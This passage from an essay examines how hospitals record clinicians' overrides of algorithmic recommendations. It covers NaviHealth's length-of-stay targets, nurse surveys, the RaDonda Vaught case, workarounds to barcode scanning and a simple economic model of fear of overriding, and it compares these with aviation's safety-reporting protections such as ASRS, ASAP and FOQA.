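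NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, set such a target, according to 2023 articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman for the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth manages the care of older patients who move from hospital to a nursing home. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need to stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients.

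A case manager at the company runs the algorithm, then either asks for more days than it predicted or recommends stopping payment. One of the company's physicians makes the final decision. Asking for more days is an override, although the physician can refuse the request.

According to internal documents, the company expected case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, measured across all of a case manager's patients. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101 days.

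The 1% target leaves very little room for disagreement. If a case manager has 27 patients, as one did in the STAT articles, and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, the total is 459 days and the target allows fewer than five extra days for all of them. An association of care providers told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Approving that patient's treatment would take more than three times the group's allowance, unless other patients left early.

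The 2023 target also counted short stays, which happen when patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. By the same arithmetic, a patient who went back to hospital on the third day would free up 14 days for the case manager's other patients, so a failed recovery would bring the case manager closer to the target.

Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the length-of-stay target, even when the rules of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company put her on a performance plan and later fired her for failing to meet her goals. Those goals included the length-of-stay target, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

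UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If a case manager missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at possible reasons, but they would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone.

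The documents are good evidence that the target existed, and the spokesperson confirmed it. The evidence about discipline is weaker, because the article on the 1% target relies on interviews with three former employees, two of them anonymous, and doesn't establish how many people lost their jobs. But even by the company's account, a case manager who missed the target could expect a supervisor to ask why, and one who stuck to the predictions would not, which is enough to make following the predictions the easier choice.

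Case managers who spoke to STAT said the company refused most requests for longer stays, and some seem to have been afraid to make them. An earlier article in the series reports that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to depart from the algorithm needed retraining. Several former employees found the algorithm helpful for understanding a patient's likely needs but objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline.

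A target for agreement with the algorithm also can't show whether its predictions are good. If staff obey every prediction, the difference between predicted and actual stays will be close to zero, whether or not patients were ready to leave. If the company later added those stays to its database, its own deadlines would look like evidence of how long patients need to stay.

The appeals offer some outside check on the decisions. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) describes a lawsuit in which the estates of two patients claim that more than 90% of the denials based on the algorithm were reversed on appeal. That figure isn't the algorithm's error rate, because few patients appeal and those who do may have stronger cases. It does suggest that some denials were wrong, and case managers were well placed to notice and prevent them. UnitedHealth's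 subsidiary Optum said that the lawsuit had no merit.

### Dashboards and appraisals

A dashboard can affect staff even if it sets no target for override rates. If the fictional hospital shows ward managers each clinician's override rate, a doctor with a rate of 22% will probably have to explain it, even though rates based on 40 recommendations a month vary greatly by chance.

This kind of use may be common. Black Book Research, a healthcare survey company, polled 202 American nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 51% said AI-derived data was used in performance reviews or coaching, and 71% said activities could be traced to individual nurses. The 51% covers both friendly conversations about confusing alerts and formal warnings, so we can't tell from it how often the data leads to punishment. But 56% said managers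 treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context, which would make either conversation harder for the nurse.

Much of the monitoring that nurses complain about doesn't involve overrides. Seven current and former advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, told CalMatters (*Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse*) that nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faced criticism or a performance meeting, and that call times counted toward their monthly scores. One of them, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour until the police arrived, and knew that the call would distort her average for weeks. In 2024, Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated tone of voice and empathy, and one nurse said it often graded calls wrongly.

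Kaiser denies using average call times to assess performance or enforce limits. It says its contact-centre tools support quality assurance and have human oversight. Sanchez, who is also a union steward, had not seen anyone fired over long calls.

The Kaiser accounts are about how long nurses talk on calls, not about overrides. The closest example to an override involves the script that nurses must follow on the phone. One nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just received a terminal diagnosis, but held back because she feared discipline for going off script. It is reasonable to expect a similar fear where software recommends the next step, but the accounts don't establish that Kaiser nurses have been punished for rejecting such a recommendation.

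Some nurses instead report that they can't override the system at all. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, opens with a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real ones. She has to work a shift she asked not to work because she can't find anyone able to override the scheduling software. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that a psychiatric nurse in Missouri told the researchers nobody at his workplace could change the schedules published by Timpani, a program used in more than 130 HCA Healthcare hospitals. HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients' needs require it.

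Both statements could be true if the leaders have a power that their staff don't know about or rarely see used. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't determine how common such experiences are. The research rests on eight focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60, all of them members of National Nurses United, a union that has criticised hospitals' use of AI. HCA called the comments of 16 people affiliated with a union an unreasonable way to measure the tool's effect.

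In *Risky Business*, a survey by the union National Nurses United, 29% of nurses said they could not override an AI system when they disagreed with how it had classified a patient. An override log can't show these disagreements. If the software offers no way to reject its classification, the override rate is zero and every case looks like an acceptance.

National Nurses United wants nurses to have the right to override AI when clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or discharge. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the union has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations whose demands include this protection, and CalMatters mentions a California bill against retaliation. The campaign is evidence that nurses take the risk of discipline seriously, but it doesn't show how often hospitals punish overrides.

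### A search of the record after a death

The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught shows how an override record can be used after a fatal mistake. Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In December 2017 she went to an automated dispensing cabinet to get Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due for a scan. This account follows Brett Kelman's 2022 reports for NPR and Kaiser Health News.

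Vaught typed "VE" to find Versed, but the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which gave her access to more drugs, typed "VE" again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles and stops a patient from breathing. Vecuronium comes as a powder that the nurse has to mix, while Versed is a liquid, and the vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. Vaught gave Murphey the drug and left her unmonitored, and Murphey died the next day.

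Vaught promptly admitted her mistake. The hospital fired her, the state's nursing board later revoked her licence, and prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The prosecutors treated the override as reckless and based the homicide charge partly on it. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

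The cabinet's record was strong evidence that Vaught had withdrawn the paralysing agent and had bypassed the normal route to get it. It also helped to explain the mistake, since the normal route offers only a patient's approved drugs, and a nurse using it is much less likely to pick a paralysing agent that nobody has prescribed.

The cabinet's record was much weaker evidence of Vaught's state of mind. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and consciously disregards it, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice a serious risk that they should notice. A record may show that a warning appeared on a screen, but not that the nurse took it in. It also can't show whether she read the label on the vial or should have stayed with the patient afterwards. The prosecution needed other evidence on these points, including Vaught's own statements.

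A single override also can't show whether overriding was unusual. Vaught said that nurses used overrides every day and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. Her lawyer argued that the hospital had told nurses to use them to get around delays caused by a change to its records system. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems with the cabinets were resolved weeks before Murphey died. A jury would need to know how often other nurses on the same unit overrode the cabinet that month, and for which drugs, to weigh these claims. If Vaught's figure is right, the override was close to routine, and her failure to read the label deserves more weight than her decision to bypass the pharmacist's check.

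The state's lead investigator testified that Vanderbilt bore a heavy share of the responsibility, but prosecutors charged only Vaught. The case illustrates the problem of many hands that Bovens describes, because the cabinet's record did not show who had decided how it should list its drugs or which ones an override should unlock.

After the verdict, the American Nurses Association warned that criminal charges for medical errors would discourage nurses from reporting them. The trial can't confirm that prediction, but a nurse who followed the case could reasonably conclude that promptly admitting her error had not protected Vaught.

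### What surveys reveal about evasion

The best-documented way staff respond to record-keeping is by adjusting the records. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of 100 respondents reported resistance or evasion. One described people making mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. An auditor who saw only the records on the day of the audit would have found nothing wrong. Another respondent wrote that evasion was a "huge" problem at first and that some people still tried it.

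The same survey also found benefits. Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. One said employees had become more careful in recording customers' orders and details. Another respondent attributed some of the evasion to employees who lacked the skill to use the technology. Training would help those employees, but it would not stop the people who altered figures for an audit.

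The 23% is a rough indication at best. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants, and kept the first 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Most had no more than five years' experience. They were reporting on other people's behaviour and would have missed any evasion that was successfully hidden from them. The survey also asked about records of every kind, so the share who evade an override log could be much higher or lower.

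Black Book's survey is more directly relevant because the respondents described their own behaviour with clinical AI. It found that 38% of the nurses felt safe overriding it, and 33% said they were less willing to report a *near miss*, an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't. TechTarget reports the first finding as "feel safe overriding with AI", so its meaning depends on the exact survey question. The other 62% may include nurses who were unsure or whose software doesn't allow overrides, as well as nurses who were afraid to override it.

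Even if Black Book had drawn the 202 nurses at random, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, and a sample that attracted unhappy nurses would be less accurate. The survey also can't show whether nurses skip reports out of fear or lack of time. In the same poll, 63% of nurses said that AI tools had added tasks without removing any, and an exhausted nurse may skip a report even if she trusts her manager.

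In another answer, which points more directly to surveillance, 52% of the nurses said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the sequence of care to avoid negative flags. If clinicians at the fictional hospital did this, the times in the log would no longer show when they made a decision. A reviewer might conclude that a doctor had seen a blood result before she ordered a drug, when in fact she had waited to enter the order until the screen looked right.

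### Workarounds to barcode scanning

Staff can also avoid creating an override. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on a drug before giving the drug. The software compares both with the doctor's order and warns the nurse if they don't match. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues observed nurses, interviewed staff and analysed the scanners' override logs at five American hospitals.

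They identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, door frames or belt rings, and scanned the copy instead of the wristband. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them on one cart. A nurse who scans a copy can give a drug to the wrong patient while the software records a match. The log then contains an acceptance and no sign that the check was skipped.

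Most of this probably had little to do with fear. Koppel and colleagues found 31 types of cause, including torn labels, dead batteries, poor wireless connections and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. A manager might be tempted to set a target of 5% for medications. If a wristband won't scan, the honest course is to override the alert and check the patient's identity another way, but a nurse under pressure to meet the target would have a reason to scan a copy of its barcode on the door instead. That would lower the override rate while raising the risk of treating the wrong patient.

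Nurses also shift their effort toward whatever the software monitors. Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding in Medication Administration*, observed nurses in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. When goals conflicted, the nurses gave higher priority to activities that the new system tracked, such as giving drugs on time. That helps patients if the tracked activity is the most important one, but a nurse may have something more urgent to do.

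Scanning is still worthwhile despite workarounds. In *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (2010), a study at one hospital, Poon, Keohane and colleagues found errors other than wrong timing in 11.5% of doses given without the technology and 6.8% of those given with it. But workarounds make a check's log look more reliable than it is.

### An economic model of the fear of overriding

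Following a recommendation is easier than altering a record or scanning a copied barcode, and economists have worked out when an operator will do so against her own judgement. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) assume that a recommendation both informs people and becomes a default, and that an error hurts the operator more if she made it by departing from that default. The extra harm might come from an audit or a lawsuit, or it might be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more keenly when they measure it against a reference point such as the recommended action.

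In a simplified version of the model, the doctor chooses between two possible doses, exactly one of which is right. She estimates that the recommended dose has probability *q* of being wrong. Any error gives her a loss of 1, because she cares about the patient. An error after an override adds a further loss of *d*, because an inquiry would follow.

If she accepts, her expected loss is *q*. If she overrides, she will be wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so her expected loss is (1 − *q*)(1 + *d*). She does better to override only if *q* is greater than (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*). With no extra penalty (*d* = 0), the threshold is 50%, and she chooses the dose that is more likely to be right. She has to be more than 75% sure of her own dose if *d* is 2, and more than 90% sure if *d* is 8.

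A doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that the recommended dose of a blood thinner is too strong for a frail patient. If either mistake, wrongly accepting or wrongly overriding, carries a loss of 1 for her, her expected loss is 0.7 if she accepts and 0.3 if she overrides, so she halves the dose. If a wrong override carries an extra penalty of 2, her expected loss from overriding rises to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and she gives a dose that she believes is probably wrong.

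Now suppose she meets 100 such patients, and that her estimates are accurate:

| Her estimate that the recommendation is wrong | Patients | Errors if she overrides | Errors if she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 70% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 70 |

With no extra penalty for overriding, she overrides the recommendations for all 100 patients and makes 30 errors. With an extra penalty of 2, she overrides only for the last 20 patients. She makes 2 errors among those and 52 among the 80 whose recommendations she accepts, so 54 patients get the wrong dose instead of 30.

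The hospital's figures on overrides would nevertheless improve. Errors after an override would fall from 30 to 2, and the share of appropriate overrides would rise from 70% to 90%. A manager who reviewed only overrides would conclude that the threat of an inquiry had made the doctor more careful. The hospital would find the other 52 errors only if it also reviewed acceptances. The hospital would also lose the doctor's comments on 80 patients, most of whom needed a different dose.

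A target like NaviHealth's can have an even stronger effect, because an override counts against the operator whether or not it was right. In the same simple setting, suppose every override carries a fixed penalty *k* for the doctor and errors carry no extra penalty. She will override only if *q* exceeds (1 + *k*)/2. If *k* is 0.5, she again needs to be 75% sure. If *k* is 1, meaning she minds the penalty as much as harming a patient, she won't override even when she is certain that the recommendation is wrong.

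McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that an algorithm could sometimes withhold its recommendation, so that there is no default to depart from. The dosing system might recommend a dose only when that dose is very likely to be right, and otherwise show just the patient's kidney result and age. This would protect the doctor's judgement in doubtful cases, though an inexperienced doctor might miss having the advice.

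The model doesn't show how large the extra penalty is in any real workplace, and it may often be small. The Allegheny County screeners needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a score, but they still departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. Doctors override most drug alerts, so few can believe that an ordinary override will ruin them. The effect should be strongest where managers investigate particular overrides or set targets for agreement with the system, and where an error can lead to a lawsuit.

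### Experiments in which accountability reduced over-reliance

Experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues suggest that people should still be held accountable for how they use an automated system, even if fear of consequences makes them follow it. The researchers studied *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other information. This can lead to *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and *errors of commission*, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice although better information contradicts it.

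In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, but which they could check against other instruments. The researchers held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, others for a narrower part of the task, such as response speed, and another group for nothing.

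The students who were accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't have the same benefit.

The finding may not carry over fully to professionals. A student in a simulation has much less to lose than a doctor who fears for her licence. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so they can't be sure that feeling accountable made pilots check more. Careful pilots may be more inclined to say that they feel accountable.

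### How the model and the experiments fit together

The model and the experiments are consistent because they involve different penalties for errors. In the model, an error carries a heavier penalty only if it follows an override, so the operator can protect herself by accepting the system's advice. Students held accountable for accuracy could not protect themselves this way, because following wrong advice also counted as an error.

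Suppose the fictional hospital treats all serious errors alike, and the prospect of a review raises the doctor's loss from a serious error from 1 to 3, whether she accepted or overrode the recommendation. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the recommendation is wrong, her expected loss is 2.1 if she accepts it and 0.9 if she overrides it. She therefore overrides it and halves the dose, as she would have done without a review.

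The higher stakes may also make her check more often. Suppose a recommendation looks unremarkable but has a 5% chance of being wrong. A thorough check would reveal any error, but the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.1 for her. If each error means an ordinary loss of 1, accepting the recommendation unchecked has an expected loss of 0.05, so checking isn't worth the effort. If every error means a loss of 3, the expected loss rises to 0.15 and she checks. If the extra loss applies only to errors after overrides, the expected loss from accepting unchecked is still 0.05, so she has no more reason to check than before.

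Who the operator answers to also matters. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the psychological research and concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thought when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose preferred answer they don't know. The audience should also be well informed and interested in accuracy and in how people reached their decision. When people do know what the audience wants, they tend to give that answer, and NaviHealth's case managers knew their company's preferred answer to within 1%.

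If the hospital asks doctors to explain only their overrides, it shows them that it prefers acceptance, however politely it phrases the question. The short questions after a random 2% of acceptances, suggested earlier, would make that preference harder to guess. The hospital also shouldn't penalise only errors that follow an acceptance. With an extra penalty of 2 for those errors, the doctor would override whenever she thought there was more than a 25% chance that the recommendation was wrong, so she would reject a lot of sound advice.

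Even if a hospital treats mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances alike, a court or a newspaper may judge a doctor more harshly for a mistaken override. Overriding may therefore still carry extra personal risk for doctors under the fairest internal policy.

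## How aviation keeps safety data apart from discipline

Civil aviation has faced the hospital's problem for decades. A regulator, an employer or a court may want to use safety data against pilots, and aviation has different safeguards against each. It also treats written reports differently from automatic recordings.

AVweb's *FOQA*, a legal commentary that predates the current American rules, points out that pilots can choose what to put in a report but can't edit a recording. In an override log, the person who overrides the system controls only what goes in the reason box.

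### Sending reports to an outsider

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to another organisation, so that August it arranged for NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anybody else who notices a safety problem.

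According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each report has an identification strip with the reporter's details, which NASA staff can use to ask for more information. NASA then time-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify the reporter or others involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for this information, and said in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

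The returned strip also lets a pilot prove that she reported on time without showing the FAA what she wrote. Suppose she climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude and a controller tells the FAA. The FAA can investigate using the controller's evidence, and may find that she broke a rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent, it hadn't found her in violation during the previous five years, and she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

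The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or events that reveal a lack of qualification or competence. NASA tells people not to submit reports about crimes or accidents, and if it receives any, it forwards them with the names left in. Reports about crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports about accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. A hospital scheme with the same exclusions would not protect a nurse in RaDonda Vaught's position, because her patient died.

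Once NASA returns the strip, it can no longer ask the reporter follow-up questions, and nobody can tell from the stored reports whether one pilot has made the same mistake repeatedly.

### A joint committee inside the company

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) keeps reports closer to the people who can act on them, because employees report to a programme at their own company. The programme operates under an agreement between the company, the FAA and usually a union. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes the committee that reviews the reports, with one member each from management, the employee group and the FAA.

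The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what to do about it. Each member must find the solution acceptable, even if some would prefer a different one. If they can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, or about a medical or qualification issue, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it, even if the employees' representative disagrees.

If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The committee may still require training or counselling, and an employee who doesn't complete it loses the protection. The FAA says personnel files and official training records should not mention these measures. The programme keeps its own record of them, and once a year the committee checks whether they worked. The committee can also recommend changes to the company's procedures. The company may refuse, but the programme records its reasons.

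Unlike NASA, the programme can keep track of names. Its manager tells the committee when one person is involved in several violations, so the committee can help a pilot who keeps making the same mistake. But employees have to trust the committee not to pass on what it knows.

A report can also expose a colleague. Suppose a first officer reports that his captain descended too early. If the captain hasn't reported it himself, the committee may invite him to do so. If he does, he gets the same consideration as the first officer. If he declines, the committee refers the possible violation to the FAA. Override logs expose people this way all the time, because most of the people in them never volunteered anything.

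The programme excludes reports that involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, along with intentional or reckless conduct. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, an employer may still discipline someone who has reported an event if it has evidence of the event from another source. An airline that records every flight will often have such evidence, so protecting the reports isn't enough.

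### One flight through a monitoring programme

*Flight data monitoring* is the routine analysis of recorded flight data to find safety problems. In the United States it is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, or FOQA. The recordings can include overrides. FAA (1998) listed unusual autopilot disconnections among the events airlines had documented in an early trial.

Suppose an airliner on autopilot is descending steeply towards a runway. The captain disconnects the autopilot at 1,500 feet and levels off for a few seconds. A recorder stores the altitude, speed, rate of descent and state of the autopilot throughout the flight. The airline later collects the data on a memory card or by radio.

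The airline's software compares the data with limits the airline has chosen and flags any *exceedance*. If the limit below 2,000 feet is a descent rate of 1,200 feet per minute and the aircraft descended at 1,500, the software flags the descent. It also flags the disconnection. These flags don't show whether the captain made a mistake or corrected one.

An analyst at the airline then looks at the flight without knowing who flew it. Removing the pilots' names isn't enough, because anyone with the staff rota could identify them from the date and flight number. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, only the *gatekeeper* can see such details, a pilots' representative who usually comes from their union.

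The analyst asks the gatekeeper to find out what happened. The gatekeeper telephones the captain, who explains that air traffic control kept the aircraft high until late in the approach, so the autopilot had to descend steeply to reach the runway. The gatekeeper gives the analyst the explanation but not the captain's name. The airline learns the reason for the override without asking the captain to type it while landing or telling her manager that she was involved.

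The analyst can then look for a trend. If 6% of approaches to this runway exceeded the limit (30 of 500), compared with 1% at similar airports (5 of 500), the approach itself probably needs attention. The airline might ask air traffic control to let aircraft descend earlier, then check whether the rate falls. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), an order first issued in 2003, describes how airline data on unstable approaches at particular airports and runways led to changes in checklists, pilot training and air traffic control procedures.

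Grouping the data doesn't always hide the crew's identities. If only two captains fly to a small island, managers can learn a lot about both of them from a monthly figure for that route. The airline would need to combine several months or routes before showing managers the figure.

### When pilots depart from a collision warning

The closest aviation equivalent to an entry in an override log is a pilot's response to a collision-avoidance system. If two airliners get dangerously close, the system on each aircraft can issue a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend or change vertical speed. The two systems coordinate their advisories so that the aircraft move apart. Pilots must normally follow an advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else.

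In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend, despite their collision-avoidance system's advisory to climb. The other crew was also descending, in line with their own system's advisory.

A pilot who departs from an advisory is therefore much more likely to be making a mistake than a doctor who changes a recommended dose. An airline can learn more from its pilots' compliance rate than the hospital can from its override rate, but the compliance rate still doesn't show why some pilots don't comply.

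European monitoring found that some pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster. The advisory always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but the spoken words didn't specify which way to adjust. A log would show these pilots rejecting the advice, even though they had been trying to follow it.

A later version of the software replaced the confusing message with "Level off, level off", and European rules required airliners already in service to have it by December 2015. Airbus also developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre. Disciplining the pilots for disobeying would have left the original message in place for the next crew.

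### What the American regulator gave up

Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would not continue voluntary monitoring unless a regulation protected them. In July 2000 the FAA proposed to stop using the data to punish anyone, but to keep the right to use it in "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly to that exception. Congress had also told the FAA to propose protection from enforcement in general, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

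The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) contains the final rule, 14 CFR 13.401, which drops the distinction between punitive and remedial enforcement. The FAA will not use individual-flight or aggregate data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

In return, the airline must follow a plan approved by the FAA. The plan has to describe which data the airline will collect and how it will analyse them, correct safety problems and tell the FAA about the corrections. The airline must also send the FAA aggregate data. If it doesn't correct a problem that the data reveal, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and data collected after the withdrawal have no protection under the rule.

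The FAA can still act on other evidence. It said it would use aggregate trends to decide where to send inspectors, and could take enforcement action over what they found. In the fictional example, the FAA couldn't use the recording of the captain's steep descent against her. But the trend might lead it to send an inspector, who could then report a different pilot for a violation on the same approach. The rule on NASA's reports is stricter, and generally bars the FAA from using either the reports or information derived from them in enforcement.

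AVweb had worried that such a rule would also stop pilots from using the data to defend themselves. The final text restricts only the FAA's use of the data against the airline or its employees, so it doesn't by itself prevent a pilot from using a recording that clears her.

A hospital should be careful about copying the exception for "deliberate acts", a term the rule doesn't define. Nearly everyone who overrides a system does so on purpose, as the captain did when disconnecting the autopilot, so a hospital that excluded every deliberate act would protect almost no overrides. It would need a narrower exception, such as one for knowingly breaking a safety rule without a good reason, and to say how it would recognise this.

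When the FAA issued the rule, 12 operators had monitoring programmes, nearly all of them major airlines. FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) counts 57 airlines with programmes and forecasts 12 more. The growth suggests the protection was good enough for airlines to take part, but it doesn't show that the rule caused the growth. Foreign airlines were already using such programmes successfully, and American ones might have followed anyway.

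### Why pilots also need an agreement with the airline

Section 13.401 restricts how the FAA uses a recording, but it doesn't prohibit an airline from disciplining a pilot based on the same recording. None of the elements it requires in an airline's plan concerns discipline. AOPA states that federal law forbids both the FAA and airlines from using recorder data for discipline, but 13.401 doesn't forbid airlines from doing so.

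Pilots' protection from their airline therefore depends mainly on what the two have agreed. According to AVweb, many airlines believe they may use data collected in the normal course of business to check that employees follow company rules. Pilots with a union can negotiate a ban on this in return for cooperating with the monitoring. Pilots without one have to rely on a voluntary airline policy, or on their representatives removing identities from the data, if the airline allows it.

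The gatekeeper makes such an agreement easier to trust. Because only the gatekeeper can see the names, managers can't quietly break their promise not to use them. If managers could see the names, pilots would have to trust them to keep that promise after an embarrassing incident.

Agreements can also collapse. American Airlines' safety action programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the pilots' union failed to agree on protection from discipline, although both wanted the reports to continue. Many workplaces that keep override logs have no union, so their staff couldn't bargain for protection as the pilots did.

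### Protection from disclosure

An airline may also worry that the FAA will have to release the airline's data to a journalist or a competitor under freedom-of-information law. Under Part 193 of its regulations, the FAA can designate information as protected if, among other things, people provide it voluntarily and would be less willing to do so if it became public.

The FAA's 2003 order designated monitoring data as protected. Until then, participating airlines hadn't let even aggregate data leave their premises. The order also protects pilots' identities, although the FAA doesn't expect to receive them. Exceptions allow the FAA, for example, to publish summaries without names to explain a rule change and to release data to support enforcement against criminal or deliberate acts.

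Protection from disclosure is separate from protection against punishment. eCFR's *How may I submit safety or security information and have it protected* explains that Part 193 doesn't determine whether the FAA may use protected information in enforcement. Section 13.401 determines that for monitoring data. A hospital that promises to keep its override log "confidential" should say whether it means that outsiders won't see the log, that managers won't use it against staff, or both.

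In May 2024 Congress extended the disclosure ban in the underlying statute, U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, to third parties that receive information from the FAA. Congress also gave the FAA until 12 November 2024 to review and update Part 193 so that it protects data from voluntary programmes including ASAP and FOQA. In 2025 the FAA proposed to protect information given to two more safety bodies, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Wants Some Aviation Safety Information Kept Under Wraps* (2025).

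The statute restricts the FAA and those who receive information from it, but it doesn't give an airline the right to withhold its own copies of that information from a court.

### A court orders disclosure

In August 2006 a Comair flight crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. In the lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs asked Comair for reports its employees had submitted through ASAP. A magistrate judge ordered the airline to hand over certain reports in January 2008, and District Judge Karl Forester upheld the order a month later.

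Comair argued that the reporting programme would "wither and die" without legal protection. The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union also filed briefs against disclosure, according to Claims Journal (2008). The Regional Airline Association did the same, arguing that the programme's success depended on people reporting voluntarily, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2008).

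Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), a law firm's summary, explains the judge's reasoning. The statute protected the reports from public release, but the plaintiffs would receive them under a confidentiality order. The FAA's regulations also allowed court-ordered disclosure. The judge said that if this endangered safety, Comair should ask the FAA or Congress to change the rules.

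Comair also claimed a *self-critical analysis privilege*, which some courts have used to protect an organisation's candid reviews of its own failings. Forester rejected this claim too. A court in an earlier crash case had held that ASAP material didn't qualify, partly because the reviews aren't purely internal, since the FAA takes part in them, and because the FAA may have to release the information.

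The magistrate judge had expected the programme to survive because it was so important. Flight Safety Foundation (2008), which campaigns for safer aviation, replied that he didn't appreciate how hard it had been to obtain legal clearance for confidentiality and then persuade employees to take part. He was right that the programme would survive, since the FAA was still issuing guidance for it in 2020, but its survival doesn't show whether employees became more guarded. A pilot who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her report can still submit one but leave out the most useful details.

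The people suing also had a strong claim, because families trying to establish why an aircraft crashed may need to know whether employees had warned the airline about the same danger. A confidentiality order lets them find out without publishing the reports, but it doesn't give employees the secrecy they may have expected. A hospital shouldn't promise its staff that a court will never see the log, because it can't guarantee that.

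### European and international rules

European law goes further than the American rules, because the just culture provisions of Regulation 376/2014 bind employers directly. Public authorities also must not start proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Every organisation must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules explaining how it will apply these principles.

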